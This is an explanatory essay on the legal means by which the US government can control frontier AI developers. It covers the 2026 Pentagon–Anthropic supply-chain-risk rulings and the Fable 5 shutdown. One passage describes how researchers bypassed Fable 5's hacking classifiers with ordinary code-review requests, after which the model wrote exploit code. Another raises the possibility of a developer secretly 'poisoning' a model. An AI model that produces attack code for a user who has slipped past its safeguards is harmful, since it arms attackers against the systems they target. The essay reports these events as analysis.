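These successes differ from FREAK and Juniper mainly in who used the weak product. British forces did not send their secrets on German Enigma machines, and the United States did not protect its own with rigged machines from Crypto AG. An enemy who discovered the weakness could have cut off the intelligence, but could not have used the weakness against Britain or the United States. American agencies did, however, run websites with export-grade keys and use Juniper firewalls and Windows. NOBUS is an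 attempt to get the benefits of Ultra from products that a country shares with its adversaries, which makes the country's own security depend on a secret it may lose.

The danger of hoarding a secret also depends on how much a thief would gain from it. Breaking Enigma took thousands of staff and rooms full of special machines, so a spy who learned the method would still have needed years to copy it. EternalBlue was a program that a thief could run immediately. An agency that hoards such programs has to guard them perfectly for as long as its own citizens use the flawed software, because a single leak would give a rival a working attack.

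The public record may make covert access look worse than it is, because failures cause scandals while successes stay secret. Crypto AG counts as evidence only because the CIA's history of the operation leaked. But the conditions that favoured that operation have become rarer. As encryption moved from special machines into ordinary software, governments had less reason to buy from a small Swiss manufacturer, and its market had shrunk badly by the time the CIA sold its stake.

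## By what legal means can a government control a private AI developer?

Frontier AI developers are too valuable for anyone to buy secretly, as the CIA did to control Crypto AG. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026. The US government has other means of control, ranging from contract terms that a company can reject to outright seizure. Most of them can stop a developer from doing something or penalize it for refusing, but very few can force it to supply a model. Congress wrote the main statutes for older industries, and LawAI's survey of these powers, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly require new legislation.

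### Contracts, tests and shares

A purchase contract is the mildest legal means of control. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which would override suppliers' restrictions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also describes new federal purchasing standards that demand irrevocable rights of use. A classified contract also requires staff to hold security clearances and keep what they learn secret. Contracts therefore give the government control over its own use of a model and over some knowledge of how it works. They normally don't affect the developer's other customers, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign.

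Under voluntary testing agreements, officials see a model before release and can ask for changes, but the developer can legally decline and release it anyway. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no agency has general authority to restrict frontier models, and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Refusing may still have consequences. In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

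The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that almost no statute expressly authorises such stakes, but several are worded loosely enough to permit them. The Intel deal used money Congress had set aside for chip factories. Intel received its payments early, shed most of its obligations under the grant, and gave the government shares in return. A company that has agreed to such a deal is unlikely to sue over it.

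A small ordinary stake gives a government little control, but a "golden share" could give it more because it carries special rights regardless of its size. The U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel reportedly gives it a permanent say over moving the company abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over releases.

The 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the US government would be worth about $42.6 billion. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes a wider plan in which Anthropic, Google and Meta might also give similar stakes to a public fund, though it was unclear whether they would agree. Congress would probably have to approve the scheme, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. A 1945 law also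 requires specific authorisation before an agency acquires a corporation to act on the government's behalf, which could block a majority purchase.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the main law under which a US president can order a private company to work for national defence. It dates from the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for Covid vaccines, baby formula and gas supplies to California.

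The mildest relevant power in the Defense Production Act is the Title VII authority to demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made AI developers report on training and safety tests. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the requirement as it took effect. President Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term. Reporting requirements don't restrict developers by themselves, but officials need to know that a model exists before they can control it.

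Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company, through a priority order, to serve it before other customers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power well established and notes that agencies regularly use it, including for software. For an AI model, a priority order would put the government's requests first when computing power is short.

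Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use it to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would give the state a monopoly over inputs without taking over any AI company. But the paper says it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

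According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips fit that description better than AI models, which their developers can copy at almost no cost.

The Act is also temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill that Trump signed in September, moved its expiry to 11 December 2026. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but can arguably still place orders under old ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would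 renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit may not restrain a determined president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### Powers to forbid

Export controls can stop a developer from sending a model's weights abroad, giving foreigners access to the model, or sharing technical knowledge with foreign staff. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June 2026.

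The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to stop a developer from serving a foreign customer or taking foreign money. But courts may resist broad readings of the act. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs using the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency that claims a vast power needs clear authority from Congress.

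The government can also exclude a company from its contracts, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Exclusion works only as punishment or as a warning to other suppliers, because it gives the government no control over the company's models. It may also leave the government's own agencies without access to them.

Classification could restrict both knowledge of AI research and its release, but it mainly covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. It does not cover a laboratory's private research unless the work falls under a classified contract or another special law. Orders under the Invention Secrecy Act apply only to patent applicants, and AI developers rely mostly on trade secrets rather than patents. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights lack the human author that copyright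 requires, and that many training improvements are too diffuse to patent.

A general ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. The government could reply that weights are numbers that run a machine and are unreadable to humans. Bernstein's case over encryption code did not settle whether that argument would succeed.

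### Seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against its will. The ruling would be a serious obstacle to a president who tried to seize an AI laboratory without authorisation from Congress, but not to one acting under a clear statute.

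US statutes have allowed the government to seize private property. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory military orders. But Congress was thinking of factories, and a court might not accept that model weights, or the laboratory that trained them, are a plant.

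The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, so it would have to pay for an AI developer even if the seizure were lawful. OpenAI's valuation in March was about 28 times the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all its Defense Production Act funding in 2027.

Taking only a copy of the weights might cost the government much less. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as private property under the Takings Clause. Musser explains that a court would first ask whether the government had destroyed all the property's economic value. If it had not, the court would weigh the owner's loss, investors' reasonable expectations, and how closely the action resembled an ordinary expropriation. Publishing the weights would destroy the secret, but a copy kept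 inside the NSA might leave the developer's business almost intact, so the government could argue that it owed little. The government can also sometimes take property without paying in an emergency, which is when it would be most likely to seize a model.

### What if a developer refuses?

If a developer sells hosted access to its model but refuses to supply the Pentagon, the government's chance of forcing it to comply depends on exactly what officials demand.

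| Demand or measure | Could it compel supply? | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to a model on sale, on the usual terms | Yes, with a DPA priority order | Well established |
| The same model without the developer's usage rules | Perhaps, under the DPA | Contested |
| A retrained model | Doubtful | Untested |
| A copy of the weights | Perhaps, by seizure | Untested |
| Export controls or exclusion from contracts | No, they only punish refusal | Depends on the order |

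The second demand, for a model without usage rules, depends on whether that model counts as a different product. The government would argue that it is the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the terms. The developer would reply that its rules are part of the service, so the government is demanding a product the developer doesn't sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government, but neither argument is certain to win. Joel Dodge of Vanderbilt University said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, as quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

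If a model refuses military requests, the Pentagon needs the developer to retrain it. Officials could argue that the Defense Production Act covers retraining, because it defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But the Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an existing one. A developer could probably use the same defence against an order for a model it had never sold to anyone.

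Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because it sought a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows some compulsion. The developer could also argue under the First Amendment that training a model involves editorial choices and that the state may not force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some decisions made by algorithms as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

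A developer would probably comply before these questions were answered. Because disobeying a DPA order can be a crime, the safest course would be to comply under protest and ask a court to temporarily halt the order, which it can do within days. The threat of an order may also be enough to change a company's mind.

### What full control demands

In December 1917, with wartime freight backed up on its way to the Atlantic ports, President Wilson took over most American railways under a law Congress had passed the year before. Congress then guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on their average operating income over three earlier years. A new federal agency pooled locomotives and wagons, set fares and wages, and became responsible for nearly two million workers. It relied on railway executives to run the system. Wages and other costs rose faster than fares, and federal control had cost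 the Treasury more than $1 billion by the time the companies got their railways back in March 1920.

The people who know how to train a frontier model can leave when their company changes owner, whereas a railway's tracks and locomotives stay. The blogger jhallard, who spent several years at a frontier laboratory, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that coercion could therefore destroy what the state wants. Much of their skill is unwritten judgement about which experiments to trust. The best researchers are often rich already, care about their employer's mission, and can move freely between companies because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

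In jhallard's imagined case, the government forces a company to retrain its model, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month. Their departure slows other projects, and investors start to treat political interference as a risk. The company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered, so the government guarantees its debts and demands board seats and more classified work. The government ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

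The details of the story are invented, and people in the industry benefit if governments believe it. A laboratory can also lose senior staff and stay at the frontier, as OpenAI did after some left to found Anthropic. As models take over more AI research, laboratories may depend less on particular people. But a seized model goes out of date within months, and the government would still need someone to train the next one.

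### Soft nationalisation

In 2024, the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government was unlikely to merge the AI laboratories into a new Manhattan Project. They expected soft nationalisation instead, and listed 13 sets of controls that the government might gradually combine, each ranging from light to heavy. Oversight, for example, might range from monitoring to permanently stationing officials inside a laboratory. Other sets covered board seats, training runs, customers, computing power, security and shareholdings. They expected the government to choose whichever combination met its security needs, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

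The US government has tried contract terms, early testing, export controls and an approved list of customers, and has discussed shareholdings, but it has not taken over a frontier developer. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn does refer to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", according to The Cairo Review.

Government control has escalated much less steadily than Cheng and Katzke expected. Trump scrapped Biden's reporting requirements. The Pentagon apparently dropped its threat to use the DPA against Anthropic within days, in favour of excluding the company, according to Lawfare. The Commerce Department eased its June order within weeks. Cheng and Katzke also expected the government, by default, to avoid measures that held back American research, yet that order cut off access to a leading American model within the United States. These events better fit the Cairo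 Review's prediction that control may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

Critics of the theory doubt that the obstacles to full nationalisation would stop a seriously alarmed government. If most members of Congress believed that a private laboratory was about to build something that could overpower the state, they could authorise the government to seize the laboratory and borrow the money to pay for it. *Youngstown* would then offer the owners little protection, though the government would still have to persuade the researchers to stay.

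## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic settle?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether the government or the company that trained an AI model decides how the military may use it. Two federal courts reached opposite results. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it may not cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or from other customers. Neither ruling lets the Pentagon force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits.

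### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used special versions of the model, called Claude Gov. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

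In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an official who may lawfully read one person's public posts could use a model to read everybody's. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models might one day resolve the objection about weapons, but resolving the one about surveillance would require new law.

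Michael worried about what would happen during an operation. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. Then an Anthropic executive, talking to another Pentagon supplier, questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

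### The ultimatum

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems, and shut it out of federal work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, confirmed press reports of this second threat in court, and the government did not dispute her account. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

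Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

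These measures went far beyond cancelling a contract. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

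### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth used two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack through their suppliers. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that Act, legal challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March. The other case, in California, also covered the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

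| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

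On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked all the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, this left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

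### The California ruling

Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on almost every point. She held that section 3252 is about covert acts such as sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and insisted on them in a contract negotiation, which does not make a supplier an adversary of the United States.

She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. A provider can do that to a model it hosts, but Claude Gov runs on systems that Anthropic cannot reach. The company cannot see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or switch it off, and a new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon tests and approves it. The government's lawyers stopped defending Michael's claim and argued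 instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited its hostility in the press as a reason for distrust. Lin thought officials who feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel the company's services, kept negotiating with it, or discussed working with it on Mythos, the model the NSA was reportedly using.

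The process also had serious defects. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Hegseth had done so. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. But Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

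### A supplier's influence as a security risk

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result mainly because of how they read the word "manipulate". According to Anthropic's later petition, Katsas read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive required. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called this manipulation a certainty rather than a risk. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode.

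The majority then asked whether this influence endangered national security. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. The dispute over the overseas operation had already left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as expected.

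This only partly conflicts with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the Pentagon, because the two courts were partly looking at different stages. Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude once it is running on military systems, but it shapes that copy's behaviour beforehand, in training. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that Claude would not answer some of its requests. This is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

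The majority's reasoning is hard to confine to Anthropic. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, which is manipulation in Katsas's sense. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that also describes every other supplier's models. The statute has other limits, since Hegseth also had to find that removing Claude was necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive would do, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). But courts tend to defer to a defence secretary on both questions.

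Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Signing the Pentagon's contract might not have removed the risk that the majority described. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance, whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. If the danger lies in training, a government that controls only how a model is used must still trust whoever trained it, test the model far more thoroughly, or take over the training.

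### Did the government punish speech?

The two readings of the statutes can coexist because one law mentions an adversary and the other does not. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. The courts' findings about motive are much harder to reconcile.

Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a $200 million contract. After Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon went on negotiating. It acted only when the talks failed, so the majority concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the passage. Lin answered a similar argument by pointing out that the two limits were old as well. The Pentagon had worked under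 them for about two years without calling them a security risk, and it punished Anthropic a day after Amodei's public refusal.

Neither timeline proves much, because the refusal and the public criticism came at the same time. The judges also applied different legal tests. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to show it would have done the same anyway.

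The scope of the measures is better evidence. A failed negotiation can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a bootmaker had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth announced this before anyone had written the risk assessment. The D.C. Circuit judged only the narrower exclusion, so its finding may be defensible even if Lin was right about the campaign as a whole.

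The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. The majority found it sufficient that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest the decision afterwards. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the decision, since it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. She relied partly on an August decision by the D.C. Circuit itself, in favour of a company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

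### Elected government and the right to refuse

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither chose Anthropic's management. If a supplier's terms forbid what the law permits, a private company is in effect setting military policy. Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology.

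Anthropic's best argument is that it was only a seller. It did not ask to approve operations in general, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government remained free to do anything the law allowed with another company's model. A company has little freedom to decline a contract term if it can lose far more than the contract by doing so. Other companies will learn not to disclose their doubts about a model's safety, which would leave the government worse informed about what it is buying.

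These principles conflict less than the two sides suggested. The government can decide military policy while suppliers decide what they will sell, as long as the government can buy from somebody else.

### Why did the Pentagon not simply buy elsewhere?

To some extent, the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers.

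Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, and contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military. Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would have left Claude in those products. The government made this argument in court, but Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors.

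Officials also wanted the model. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened Anthropic, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with the company after he had recommended excluding it.

The Pentagon probably cared most about the precedent. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" terms for all its AI contracts, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. That motive explains the breadth of the February announcements better than any technical fear does, and it would also explain why quietly switching suppliers was not enough for the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit did not need to decide whether switching would have been wiser.

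### What the rulings leave open

The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to reject a model whose maker retains influence over it, and to keep that model out of its contractors' military work. Because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, no court has decided whether he could have forced Anthropic to supply the model on his terms. Neither court decided whether the military may lawfully use AI for the two purposes that Anthropic ruled out. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June rested on export law, so these cases do not settle whether that order was legal.

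The rulings may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, with all its judges if necessary. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance.

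Two days later, before any decision had been announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a reading of "manipulate" that covers every leading AI supplier gives the other judges a good reason to reconsider the ruling.

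## How did the US government come to decide when models are released?

No federal law requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model. But in the summer of 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the US government kept the company's newest models offline for most of June. It also approved the first customers for OpenAI's next model one by one and began reviewing models under rules it has kept secret. The government had started with an explicitly voluntary scheme. Ten days later, it issued an emergency order that showed developers what could happen if they did not cooperate.

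### A scheme that developers may join

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to build a review scheme. They had to develop a classified hacking test and threshold for designating a model as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting White House advisers, CISA and the Pentagon.

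A participating developer first asks the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can let officials use it for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets it, under terms that protect trade secrets. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help the people who defend critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that.

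The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought it significant that an intelligence agency would lead the evaluation of commercial products, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Because the test is classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models will pass the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it normally can on federal standards. The NSA probably understands hacking better than any other American agency, but it reportedly uses these models itself, so it has its own reasons to want them early.

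Section 3 of the order ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. The statement covers only section 3, however, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws and prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order. The Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

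### The flaw in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only selected organisations could use it. Anyone could use Fable 5, so Anthropic protected it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the Washington think tank CEPA.

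Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the classifiers. By Anthropic's account, they essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Such requests are hard to block because programmers make them every day for good reasons. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, and that a scramble of about 24 hours followed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

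The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

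Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government could easily repeat the tests.

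### Why the order shut the models down for everyone

Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, so the order covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle as well as one in Toronto. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that evening, so it switched off both models for everyone.

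Two weeks later, Lutnick partly relented. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, because officials had a list of the organisations using Mythos 5, while Fable 5's safety depended on its filters stopping misuse by unknown users.

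Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so.

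Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a large allocation of computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic came out of the shutdown offering much more than the early access that Order 14409 had only invited developers to give.

### Was there a reason to act so fast?

A government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a model open to hundreds of millions of people cannot spend months consulting the public. A jailbreak is text, so a good one can spread within hours, and the attacks it makes possible may do lasting damage. A mistaken shutdown disrupts customers' work, loses them money, and deprives security staff of models they relied on, but the government can reverse it. If officials honestly believed that Fable 5 would now write serious attacks for anyone who asked, switching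 it off before checking was defensible.

But the order did not fit that danger. It barred only foreigners, though an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was never open to the public. Barring foreigners from both models makes more sense as a measure against foreign intelligence services, but the reported trigger was a flaw in the public version's filters.

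The government could also have checked more before acting. If Anthropic's tests are right, running Amazon's requests on a few older models would have shown that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, so the shutdown removed very little danger. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair account of CAISI's view, the government had little reason to issue an emergency order over the old safeguards.

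Rasser wants the government to be able to act within 72 hours, but objects that in June it relied on one company's unvalidated claims about another. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and also competes with it. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether his department had judged all models by the same standard, and who had carried out the technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

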